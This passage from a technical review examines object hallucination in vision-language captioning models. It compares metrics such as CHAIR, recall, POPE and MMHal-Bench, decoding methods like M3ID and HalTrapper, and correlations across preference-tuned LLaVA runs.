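At a recall of 66%, the filter leaves a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 7.1, compared with 6.8 for Lee's early-stopped base model, although one would expect a classifier that looks for errors to do better than early stopping. The two studies used the same model and similar prompts but different samples of photographs, so the values are only roughly comparable. When Sun and colleagues let the classifier choose each sentence from three candidates, the result was slightly better, with a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 6.4 at a recall of 68%.

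### Training a model when to stop

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) trace overlong captions to training descriptions, which may contain details too small for the model to make out. Ordinary training lowers the probability of stopping at every word before the description ends, even if the model can recognise nothing more in the image.

Their remedy is to leave the end token out of the calculation at those positions. If $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$ and $V$ is its vocabulary, the probability of the correct next word $y$ becomes

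$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in V,\ j \neq \text{end}} e^{z_j}}$$

Training then no longer lowers the probability of the end token. The usual formula applies where the description actually ends, so the model learns to stop there.

The price in recall varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Words | Recall | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 101 → 76 | 77.1 → 74.3 | 50.0 → 36.8 |
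| MiniGPT-v2 | 87 → 62 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 38.0 → 27.0 |
| LLaVA (first version) | 58 → 40 | 64.8 → 57.1 | 35.4 → 27.0 |

The first LLaVA already wrote fairly short captions, so shortening them removed real objects as well as false ones. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2.

Yue and colleagues also retrained the first LLaVA twice, each time without a fifth of its training data. When they removed the examples that most discouraged the model from stopping, it averaged 46 words per caption, recall was 58.9%, and 27% of captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image. When they removed the examples that discouraged stopping least, it averaged 101 words, recall was 68.6%, and 47% of captions mentioned such objects. The average length of the training examples barely differed between the two runs.

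When a model ends its caption depends partly on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding noise to the image made the end token more likely, and placing a second image beside it made the end token less likely. Higher recall can therefore come from better tracking of what remains to be described, as well as from a general tendency to write longer captions.

### Learning to write like GPT-4V

Training on GPT-4V's long descriptions increased object mentions 1.8-fold in RLHF-V, the model that Yu and colleagues tested in 2023. It also raised the share of answers with a hallucinated object from 21.9% to 45.2%, and the share with any type of error from 55.5% to 75.3%.

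A rough calculation shows how much of the increase in hallucinated objects comes from the number of mentions alone. If each mention had the same independent chance of being false as before, 1.8 times as many mentions would raise the share of answers with a false object to

$$1 - (1 - 0.219)^{1.8} \approx 36\%$$

The measured figure is 9 points higher, which suggests that the additional objects were harder to get right than the original ones. The evidence for this is modest because the test had only 146 answers, giving a sampling error of about 8 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that training descriptions should match what a model can perceive. They didn't measure recall, so the test doesn't show how many of the extra objects were real.

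### Long descriptions and one-sentence captions

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between a system's average caption length and its hallucination rate. The captions averaged about nine words, which usually leaves room for only the main objects, and those are the easiest to recognise. The study also compared different systems, and differences in quality could easily hide the effect of a word or two. Even so, hallucinated objects tended to come late in the caption, at about the sixth word.

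Later work varied caption length within one model. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, the model InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. *IKOD* (2025) reports that hallucinated objects appear later than real ones in all eight models it covers, by 5 to 22% of the caption's length. Attention to the image was also lower at the words for hallucinated objects, though in some models only slightly.

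There are two likely reasons why models hallucinate more in longer captions. A model may name the obvious objects first and then run out of things it can recognise. It may also rely more on its own earlier text as the caption grows, so that after mentioning a table and plates, it adds chairs that aren't in the image. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate these effects from length itself. In one test, they cropped each image to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the caption.

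Length alone can't explain that result, since the false objects came after a smaller share of the text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from the need to stay coherent and complete when there is little left to describe. But the tests don't cleanly separate these two needs. The added sentences supply context but also use up objects the model could have named, and cropping removes objects without adding text. Running out of recognisable objects would explain both results.

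### Fewer false objects at the same length

Zheng and colleagues also built a method, HalTrapper, that reduces hallucination without shortening captions. It collects objects that the model is likely to invent, partly by asking what might lie outside the frame, and makes those words less likely as the model writes. The table compares it with another decoding method on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Captions with a false object |
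|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 76.9 | 52.2 |
| CODE | 88 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 50.0 |
| HalTrapper | 100 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 41.6 |

CODE raises precision but lowers recall, leaving F1 about the same. HalTrapper raises precision by 5 points with almost no loss of recall, so reducing hallucination doesn't necessarily reduce coverage. This makes it an exception to the link between hallucination and recall that Fazli and colleagues found in other decoding methods.

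Such results are harder to interpret without recall. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the share of captions with a false object from 53% to 29%, while the captions shrank only from 96 words to 88. But $\text{CHAIR}_i$ fell much less, from 15.3 to 13.6. Either the errors became concentrated in fewer captions or the model named fewer objects, and word counts don't show which happened.

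### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing models at equal caption length controls the wrong quantity when they differ in how many objects they name per word. RLAIF-V, for example, writes slightly more than its base model but names a third fewer categories. Matching the number of words reproduced only 0% to 22% of the improvement in $\text{CHAIR}_i$ for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, far less than matching recall did. These low percentages do not prove that the tuned models have better visual grounding.

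F1 counts both kinds of error, but it weights them in a fixed way that may not suit the user. The first and third café captions have the same F1, although one is entirely true and the other invents four objects. F1 also depends on how precision treats repeated mentions. RLAIF-V gains 1.8 points of F1 over its base model if each category counts once per caption, but loses 2.9 if every mention counts.

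A curve of recall against precision is the fairest of the three, because it shows whether one model makes fewer errors than another at the same coverage. Its weakness is that the curve depends on how one makes the model say less. When Lee simply asked the base model to describe the image "briefly", it wrote 74 words, with a recall of 79.0% and a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 11.5. Early stopping gave 13.2 at the same recall, so a tuned model could beat the early-stopping curve and still do no better than a change of prompt. (On these COCO photographs the difference between the two could be chance, but on AMBER it was clearer.)

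Comparing two models also requires a range of recall that both can reach. In the Apple study, the highest recall that the untuned LLaVA 1.6-7B can reach could help explain the BDHS model's gain. If the untuned model could reach the BDHS model's 75.6% recall just by writing longer captions, length would be enough to explain the gain. If it couldn't reach that recall at any length, tuning must have changed which objects the model names.

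## Tests of whether the named objects were seen

Researchers have tested whether a model's correct mentions come from the image or from guesses by removing the image, blacking it out or erasing single objects from it. The results show that models use the image, but often still report an erased object based on the surrounding scene.

### The score of a fixed list

The simplest blind captioner names the same ten objects for every photograph. Its score depends only on how many photographs contain each category. The calculation below is new, not a published result, and uses the object outlines in COCO's 2017 training set.

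The set has 118,287 photographs. About 64,000 of them contain a person, 13,000 a chair, 12,000 a car and 12,000 a dining table. Cups, bottles, bowls, handbags, trucks and benches each appear in between 5,500 and 9,200. Together, these ten categories account for about 144,000 of the set's 343,000 labels, counting each category once per photograph. A captioner that names all ten every time therefore scores

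$$\text{Recall} = \frac{144{,}000}{343{,}000} \approx 42\% \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{144{,}000}{10 \times 118{,}287} \approx 12\%$$

Naming only "a person" every time gives a recall of 19% and a precision of 54%.

A list written without seeing any of the photographs has more than half the recall of the untuned LLaVA 1.6-7B in the Apple study, which scores 68%. But nearly nine in ten of the objects on the list are absent, compared with about a quarter of those named by LLaVA-1.5-7B in Lee's tests. A model could still do fairly well on both recall and precision by recognising a few objects and guessing what usually goes with them.

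### Removing the image

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. Without the image, every model's accuracy fell to near chance, so the models clearly use it. But dropping 75% of the visual tokens at random lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model by only about 3%.

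Part of the reason may be that the visual encoder mixes information between patches before the tokens reach the language model, so the remaining tokens still carry some information about the missing ones. (The same may be true of the 1% of tokens that BDHS leaves visible.) However, Lan and colleagues also blacked out parts of the image or added noise before encoding, and most models stayed well above chance. A rough impression of the scene seems to be enough to answer many questions.

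Questions can also give away their answers. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that received only the question and answer options were right 49–60% of the time, compared with 57–94% when they also had the image. A prompt such as "Describe this image in detail" gives away much less, so the 49–60% figure probably overstates how well a model could caption an image without seeing it.

Models sometimes describe content in blank images. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gives the example of a model that received an entirely black image and a statement about a man washing dishes. The model answered that the image showed a person standing at a sink, presenting content from the statement as if it were in the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested four configurations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and reports such invented content for 18.5% of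 blank images.

A model can also learn to refuse to describe blank images. It would then name no objects in them, however much it guessed when describing ordinary photographs. Recall on blank images is therefore a poor measure of guessing in models trained to refuse them.

### Removing a single object

A stricter test is to erase one object and leave the rest of the scene. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects in the photographs and removed each object by painting its pixels black, blacking out the whole box around it, or replacing it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still said the object was there.

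| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Blacking out only the object leaves its outline, which can still show what the object was. For example, a black shape on the end of a lead is probably a dog. Replacing the object is the fairest test because the correct answer is then "no", but between 27% and 63% of the models' answers were still "yes". Some of those answers may be right, for instance if the edit replaced one chair and left another.

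The models did react to the edits, even when their answers stayed the same. Lan and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes":

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

This margin shrank when the object disappeared from the image but usually stayed well above its level with no image. So the object itself had contributed to the answer, but the rest of the scene was often enough to keep the answer at "yes".

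Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, ran a similar test on 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many models are trained on. They covered one object in each photograph with a black patch and asked each model whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for 49% of the edited photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B for 66%. The larger Qwen2-VL model did worse than the smaller one, with the 72-billion-parameter version right 64% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter version 94%.

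Yes/no questions draw the model's attention to an object it might never have mentioned in a caption, so these error rates don't apply to descriptions. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) comes closer to captioning by comparing how models' and people's descriptions of a scene change when an object is removed. Models' descriptions depended more than people's on large, central and visually striking objects, and less on whether the object was a person. The result held when a different program filled in the erased areas. But the study measures how much the meaning of the whole description changes, and that change can be large even if the description still names the missing object.

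### Errors that a language model would make

Mistakes offer another way to tell whether a model's words came from the image. Rohrbach and colleagues scored captioning errors with the same image-only and words-only models that they used to trace the imaginary fork. For a wrongly named object $w$ in a caption of image $I$, the two scores are

$$\text{image consistency} = P(w \mid I) \qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{R(w)}$$

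where $P(w \mid I)$ is the probability that the image-only model gives the object and $R(w)$ is the word's rank among the words-only model's predictions. If "fork" is the top prediction, its language consistency is 1. If it is third, the score is 1/3.

To see what drives these scores, Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of one captioning system. The full system hallucinated in 10.8% of its captions. The rate rose to 14.2% without attention, which lets the system focus on parts of the image, and to 25.7% without any spatial map of the image. The versions that hallucinated less also made errors more like those of the image-only model. As the simplest version trained, its errors likewise shifted from following language to following the image.

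This is good evidence that language habits cause many false mentions, but the scores provide little evidence about the true ones. If a system writes "fork" out of habit and the image happens to contain one, neither score detects the guess.

### How the influence of the image fades

Researchers can also check true mentions by running the same model twice, with and without the image. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, did this for every token of LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs. Both runs had the same prompt and the same caption so far. They then measured the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities, $p$ with the image and $q$ without it:

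$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the runs with and without it have no possible words in common. As the captions grew, the distance fell and hallucinated objects became more frequent. After about 30 tokens, the most likely word with the image was, on average, close to being the most likely word without it.

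Many of those words are articles and prepositions, which are predictable without the image. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) therefore looked at content words separately in 50 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. A word scores high if the image barely changes the model's predictions and the model already favours that word without the image. The score for content words rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth, so the image's influence does fade for the words that carry the description. The score for other words started at 0.67 and hardly changed.

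It is less clear how much of the image's weak influence late in a caption is a fault. The run without the image still includes the earlier words of the caption, which the model generated with the image. In one of Favero's examples, the caption has already mentioned a man who is probably a chef, which makes "kitchen" easy to predict. The model wrote "chef" because of the image, so "kitchen" still depends on the image indirectly. If the image had been missing from the start, the caption would probably have been about something else. Weak influence late in the caption means that the model is taking little new information from the image at that point.

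Answers that depend less on the image are somewhat more likely to be wrong. For POPE, Shin compared the log-probability of each answer with and without the image. A randomly chosen wrong answer had less support from the image than a randomly chosen right one 78–81% of the time.

### Restoring the influence with M3ID

Favero and colleagues designed a decoding method, M3ID, to counteract the fading without retraining the model. It favours words that the image makes more likely, and does so more strongly as the caption grows. If $\ell_c(y)$ is the log-probability of word $y$ with the image and $\ell_u(y)$ is its log-probability without it, the adjusted score for the word at position $t$ is

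$$\ell_c(y) + \big(e^{\lambda t} - 1\big)\big(\ell_c(y) - \ell_u(y)\big)$$

At the preferred setting of $\lambda = 0.02$, the factor $e^{\lambda t} - 1$ is about 0.2 at the tenth token, 0.8 at the thirtieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. The method makes no adjustment when the model assigns a high probability to the next word, because otherwise it would penalise obvious words like "the" and spoil the grammar.

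Suppose a kitchen photograph shows a toaster but no fridge. With the image, the model gives "fridge" a probability of 28% and "toaster" 20%. Without the image, it gives "fridge" 30% and "toaster" 2%. The image therefore makes "toaster" ten times as likely and "fridge" slightly less likely. Normal decoding that picks the most probable word still writes "fridge", but M3ID writes "toaster" if the word comes at the seventh token or later.

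Favero and colleagues also used M3ID to make preference pairs for DPO. The chosen answer was a caption written with M3ID, and the rejected one kept that caption's first sentence and continued without the image. The table shows the effects on COCO captions. Their "Cover" is the same ratio as recall.

| Model and prompt | Recall: normal → M3ID → M3ID with DPO | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|
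| LLaVA-7B, "Describe the image" | 53.3 → 55.1 → 55.8 | 17.5 → 13.8 → 13.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, "in detail" | 71.1 → 67.4 → 68.9 | 35.6 → 28.8 → 28.1 |
| LLaVA-13B, "Describe the image" | 55.2 → 54.0 → 54.2 | 18.5 → 13.2 → 12.6 |
| LLaVA-13B, "in detail" | 67.0 → 68.2 → 67.7 | 31.8 → 27.5 → 26.9 |

Hallucination fell in every case, while recall rose in some and fell in others. M3ID is designed to increase the image's influence, so recall is evidently a poor measure of it. This is clearer at stronger settings, such as $\lambda = 0.1$, where the 7B model's recall on short descriptions dropped from 53.5% to 45.5% because the method began to avoid anything predictable. For a photograph of a man with a dog on a lead, it left out the man because the lead already implied that someone was holding it.

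The benefit for captions may not be general. Shin tried a similar correction of constant strength on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the share of object mentions that were false rose from 25.7% to 28.2%. Captions shrank from 84 words to 70, with almost no change in recall. Among other differences between the studies, Shin's baseline always took the most likely word, while Favero's picked words partly at random, which may have left more errors to fix.

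Shin also tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with a form of DPO in which the rejected answers were ones the model gave without the image. Recall rose only from 79.1% to 79.5%. BDHS also uses rejected answers from a model with little or no access to the image, and it raised recall by 7 points in the Apple study. One obvious difference is that Shin's chosen answers were short replies to questions, while those used for BDHS came from LLaVA-Instruct. Shin's test used 2,347 pairs and a different base model, so it can't establish that much of the BDHS gain came from the chosen answers, but it is consistent with that suspicion.

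### Objects that models perceive but leave out

Low recall doesn't necessarily mean poor vision. In *Two Causes, Not One*, Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a model that denied there was a spoon in a photograph of a person holding one. Their attention maps show that the model focused on the spoon's location. They conclude that it had detected the spoon's features but had too little confidence in them to answer "yes".

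Attention to a region is weak evidence that the model recognised what is there. In the same study, strengthening attention to the regions that already had the most made the model answer "yes" more often, whether or not the object was present. The model might therefore have attended to the hand because that is where a spoon would be.

Probes give more direct evidence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, here to tell whether an object is in the image. Li and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary photographs and tested them on the ones with a patched-out object. The probes were correct about 95% of the time, even late in the network, compared with about 81% for the models' own answers. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which removes essential parts of objects, likewise found that one open model's internal states distinguished edited from original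 images better than its answers did.

A probe shows that a classifier can be trained to find the information, but the model may be unable to use it when generating text. These tests also concern objects that models wrongly report, so they are only indirect evidence about objects that models leave out.

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Not Blind but Silenced*, that visual information survives inside the model but language habits override it. They tracked how highly each layer ranked candidate words, for normal photographs and for plain blocks of colour. The rankings were steady for plain colour but fluctuated in the middle layers for photographs, and Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a contest between image and language. The fluctuations show that the image's content affects those layers, but they could have causes other than such a contest, and they don't identify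 any particular object that the model saw and left out.

One decoding method strengthens image features that stay stable when the program pastes an out-of-place object into the background, such as a car on a football pitch. It cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 48.3% to 40.4%. The reduction is useful, but it doesn't show that the model has begun to mention objects in the image that it had been suppressing.

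The simplest way to show that a model can perceive something it left out is to change the prompt. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a specific task omit safety-critical things that they report when the prompt is open. Models could also omit objects they recognise when writing captions. If a tuned model names more objects than its base model, asking the base model about the extra objects would help to show whether it had already recognised them.

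### Requiring a box as well as a name

Grounding-Bench, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLaVA-Grounding*, requires a model to show where each object is. It has 1,000 COCO photographs with 7,000 labelled objects. The model describes the photograph and draws a box for each thing it mentions. A mention counts only if GPT-4 judges that the name fits the object and the box overlaps the labelled one enough:

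$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}} > 0.5$$

Grounded recall is the share of labelled objects that pass both tests, and grounded precision is the share of the model's boxes that do.

| Model | Grounded recall | Grounded precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with numbered marks on the image | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-Grounding | 28.6 | 52.7 |
| BuboGPT | 26.2 | 37.2 |
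| CogVLM-Grounding | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| Shikra | 21.1 | 39.8 |

These scores are far below the usual name-only recall, but much of the gap arises because Grounding-Bench counts individual objects rather than categories. A caption of a room with six chairs has to account for all six. Some of the models also wrote very short captions when they had to draw boxes.

Zhang and colleagues don't report name-only recall for the same models, but one of their worked examples allows a comparison. It uses the car-park photograph from *Visual Instruction Tuning*, which has twelve labelled objects in five categories. The sample description mentions the SUV, three people and their travel bags. Name-only recall is 40%, or 60% if "travel bags" counts as suitcases. Grounded recall is 25%, because only the three people pass. The SUV doesn't count because its box is around a different car. Name-only recall doesn't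 detect this error, since both are cars.

A correct box is better evidence than a name alone, but it doesn't prove that the model saw the object before naming it. In LLaVA-Grounding, a separate detection model draws the boxes, using the image and a signal from the language model. If the language model names chairs only because dining rooms usually have them, the detector can still find them in the image. GPT-4V also relied on an outside program, which marked the objects in advance.

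### A control for recall

The missing evidence is a comparison between recall with the true image and recall with the wrong one. The easiest way to make it is to score the caption of a different photograph against the labels of the original. Because the prompt is the same for every photograph, this only requires shuffling a model's saved captions and recalculating recall.

The comparison should be separate for common and rare objects. Let $p$ be the share of photographs that contain an object, $h$ the share of those whose captions name it, and $f$ the share of the other photographs whose captions name it anyway. A randomly chosen caption names the object with probability $ph + (1-p)f$, so the gap is

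$$h - \big[\,p h + (1-p) f\,\big] = (1-p)(h-f)$$

The rates for naming each object in this example are invented:

| | Person | Toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs containing it ($p$) | 54% | 0.2% |
| Named when present ($h$) | 95% | 40% |
| Named when absent ($f$) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Named in a random caption | 54% | 0.2% |
| Gap | 41 points | 40 points |

The gaps for people and toasters are almost equal, although the model is much better at naming people. Even captions of the wrong photographs often mention a person, which limits how large the gap for people can be. Dividing each gap by $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of captions of the wrong photographs that mention the object, corrects for this and gives 90 points for people and 40 for toasters.

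Shuffling the photographs can show that captions depend on them, but not whether the model saw a chair or inferred it from a table. To test that, an experimenter would have to erase the chairs, have the model caption the edited photographs, and subtract the new rate of naming chairs from the original rate. Erasing an equally large patch elsewhere would show how much the editing itself changes that rate.

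Suppose a base model names chairs in 60% of the photographs that contain them, and in 25% of the same photographs after the chairs are removed. If tuning raises these figures to 75% and 40%, the gap stays at 35 points, and the extra mentions are guesses from context. If the figures become 75% and 25%, the extra mentions depend on the chairs. In the second case, the model might have become better at recognising chairs or more inclined to mention the ones it recognises, but either way its words would depend more on the image.

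No published study appears to report such a gap for recall before and after preference tuning. Lan and colleagues include AMBER's coverage score in their tests of degraded images, but they tested models as released and didn't compare tuned models with their base models. Shin and Favero and colleagues report recall before and after DPO, but only with the correct images.

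## Agreement with hallucination benchmarks

Across the Apple study's tuned models, COCO recall usually rises and falls with scores on POPE, a hallucination test made up of yes/no questions about COCO photographs. Recall tracks scores on MMHal-Bench, which uses open questions about other photographs, much less consistently, and the model with the highest recall has the lowest score on Apple's version of that test. Both benchmarks contain enough wrong labels or judgements to account for many of the small differences between models.

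### How POPE builds its questions

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed POPE because caption hallucination rates depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked the first LLaVA model for a short caption in four ways, the share of its object mentions that were false ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. POPE replaces the caption with direct questions, such as whether there is a car in the image.

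The standard version has 500 photographs from COCO's validation set and six questions about each. Three concern labelled objects, so the correct answer is "yes". The other three concern objects that COCO doesn't label in that photograph, and POPE has three ways of choosing them:

- Random questions use any absent category.
- Popular questions use the absent categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
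- Adversarial questions use the absent categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

For a photograph of a table with a cup on it, a random question might be about a giraffe, a popular one about a person and an adversarial one about a bowl. The adversarial questions are usually the hardest because they are about the objects that models tend to hallucinate. When four early models described photographs containing a dining table, 56–66% of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables.

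Each version has 3,000 questions, and half of the correct answers are "yes". Accuracy is therefore

$$\text{Accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of present objects affirmed} + \text{share of absent objects denied}\big)$$

POPE measures the share of absent objects that a model correctly says are absent, which COCO recall does not measure. However, POPE can't detect when a model leaves objects out of a description, because its questions name each object.

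POPE's main score is F1, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7% with an accuracy of only 50%. This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is stable because the first LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% when they rephrased the question. That model answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and a model that does so gets an F1 of about 66.7% with almost any wording.

Li and colleagues also compared two other models' yes/no answers with their captions. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" for 100% and 93% of the objects they had named in captions, and they named almost none of the objects they had denied. The comparison doesn't show how many objects a model affirms when asked but leaves out of its captions, and those omissions lower recall.

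The base model that Apple tuned may recognize many objects that it doesn't name in its captions. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Vicuna, the family of language models that Apple's base model also uses. That model said "yes" to 87.9% of the labelled objects it was asked about, while Apple's base model named only 68.1% of labelled objects in its captions. The photographs differ, and some of the "yes" answers must be guesses, but a gap of about 20 points suggests that tuning could raise recall substantially without improving recognition.

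### How MMHal-Bench scores open answers

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions of eight types. The types are attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counting, spatial relations, surroundings, full descriptions and a mixed group that includes reading text. One question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, although there is no jam. The photographs come from OpenImages, not COCO. Sun and colleagues picked questions that made an early LLaVA model hallucinate, so the test is especially hard for models like it.

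The judge is a text-only version of GPT-4 that can't see the photograph, so it compares the answer with a list of object categories and a human-written reference answer. Scores run from 0 to 6. An answer without a hallucination gets 3 points plus up to 3 more for being informative, so an uninformative one still gets 3. An answer with a hallucination gets at most 2. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and they recommend a second benchmark that measures helpfulness.

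In one of their own experiments, adding 83,000 yes/no questions to the first LLaVA's instruction training raised its MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 2.0 and its POPE score from 76.0 to 82.0. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, which rewards full answers, fell from 81.0 to 30.4. They didn't measure recall, but a model that had learned to answer so briefly would probably have lost much of it.

The average score can also rise when hallucination doesn't fall. Preference tuning in *MM-RLHF* (2025) raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 3.22 to 4.08. The share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.5%, so the whole gain must have come from more informative answers.

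For MMHalBench-V, Amirloo and colleagues kept the questions and scoring of MMHal-Bench but gave the judge, GPT-4o, the photograph. Both versions cover colours, positions, counts and false premises, none of which affect recall. Only about one question in eight asks for a full description, so a model could leave many objects out of its captions and still score well.

Small score differences on either version mean little. Apple's tables list two scores for the same untuned model on each version, 2.95 and 3.06 on MMHal-Bench and 2.75 and 2.71 on MMHalBench-V. Each version also has only 96 questions, which adds sampling error. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.8, a plausible value on this scale, the 95% interval around an average is about ±0.36.

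### Correlations in the Apple study

The table lists the 27 different tuned versions of LLaVA 1.6-7B in the Apple study's main results. "Corrupted" means GPT-4 made the rejected answers by adding errors to the chosen ones.

| Tuning | Recall | POPE | MMHalBench-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned base model, for comparison* | 68.13 | 86.40 | 2.75 |
| DPO, POVID, 17,000 pairs | 73.48 | 88.09 | 3.07 |
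| DPO, POVID, 5,000 pairs | 71.80 | 88.18 | 2.93 |
| IPO, POVID | 69.81 | 87.62 | 3.11 |
| SLiC, POVID | 74.32 | 88.28 | 3.15 |
| Online DPO, POVID prompts, 34B judge | 68.45 | 86.49 | 2.94 |
| Online DPO, POVID prompts, 7B judge | 67.40 | 86.54 | 2.72 |
| Mixed DPO, POVID | 74.53 | 88.03 | 3.10 |
| PPO, POVID prompts | 67.19 | 87.54 | 3.09 |
| RLOO, POVID prompts | 64.57 | 87.17 | 2.72 |
| DPO, VLFeedback, 80,000 examples | 66.67 | 81.84 | 2.99 |
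| DPO, VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs | 68.03 | 86.31 | 3.00 |
| DPO, VLFeedback corrupted, varied prompts | 68.66 | 85.59 | 3.33 |
| DPO, VLFeedback corrupted, LLaVA prompts | 70.44 | 87.63 | 2.96 |
| The same, chosen answers by GPT-4V only | 69.08 | 86.78 | 3.02 |
| The same, chosen answers by LLaVA only | 70.13 | 87.52 | 3.01 |
| DPO, RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 64.26 | 83.86 | 3.26 |
| DPO, RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs | 64.68 | 84.39 | 3.35 |
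| Online DPO, RLHF-V prompts | 68.13 | 85.40 | 3.27 |
| Mixed DPO, RLHF-V | 67.82 | 85.57 | 3.16 |
| BDHS, masked image | 75.58 | 88.75 | 2.71 |
| BDHS, masked image, online | 74.09 | 88.83 | 2.99 |
| BDHS, noisy image | 75.16 | 88.60 | 2.48 |
| BDHS, VLFeedback | 72.43 | 88.10 | 2.87 |
| POVID pairs plus BDHS, masked image | 75.05 | 88.56 | 2.72 |
| POVID pairs plus BDHS, masked image, online | 74.00 | 88.38 | 2.81 |
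| POVID pairs plus BDHS, noisy image | 75.05 | 88.58 | 2.45 |
| POVID pairs plus POVID's own image noise | 69.39 | 88.33 | 2.64 |

The correlations below are new calculations from these published scores and exclude the base model. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in a straight line, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

| Runs included | Recall and POPE | Recall and MMHalBench-V |
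|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| Without the four RLHF-V runs and the seven BDHS runs | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All 27 plus seven further variants from the appendix | 0.80 | −0.64 |

The correlation between recall and POPE is fairly robust. It is positive in every version of the calculation and rises to 0.83 if we drop the full VLFeedback run, whose POPE score is unusually low. Compared with the base model, recall and POPE moved in the same direction in 22 of the 27 runs and in opposite directions in four. In the remaining run, recall didn't change.

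The negative correlation with MMHalBench-V is much more fragile, because its sign depends on which experiments the Apple group happened to run. It comes from the RLHF-V runs, which have high MMHalBench-V scores and mostly low recall, and the BDHS runs, which have high recall and mostly low MMHalBench-V scores. Without these runs, the correlation becomes positive. The seven appendix variants all use masked or noisy images, so adding them makes the correlation more negative.

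These runs are not independent, because they all start from the same model, most use POVID's images, and many share the same chosen answers. An ordinary significance test would therefore make the correlations look more certain than they are. The correlations also may not hold for other models.

POPE and MMHalBench-V also disagree, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 27 runs, although both are supposed to measure hallucination. Among the untuned models, MMHalBench-V rises from 2.75 at 7B parameters to 3.18 at 13B and 3.46 at 34B, while recall and POPE hardly change between 7B and 13B. The 7B model tuned with BDHS beats the untuned 34B model on POPE and recall but scores far lower on MMHalBench-V. One would expect a larger model to understand images better in general, so the BDHS model's lead may be specific to COCO objects.

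### Why recall and hallucination scores disagree

RLHF-V raises the MMHalBench-V score from 2.75 to 3.26. This gain is equivalent to about 16 of the 96 answers losing their hallucinations without becoming less informative. Recall falls from 68.13 to 64.26, and the POPE score from 86.40 to 83.86.

The model may have become more cautious, which could explain all three changes. A more cautious model would make fewer doubtful claims in open answers, name fewer objects in captions and answer "no" more often on POPE, including for objects that are present. The share of "yes" answers on POPE would test this, but Amirloo and colleagues don't report it.

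Caution in captions can't be the whole explanation, though, because online DPO with RLHF-V's prompts raised MMHalBench-V just as much, to 3.27, without changing recall. The content of the RLHF-V data may also matter. Of the corrections in its first release, 20.3% concerned positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. MMHal-Bench covers all three, while recall and POPE cover none of them.

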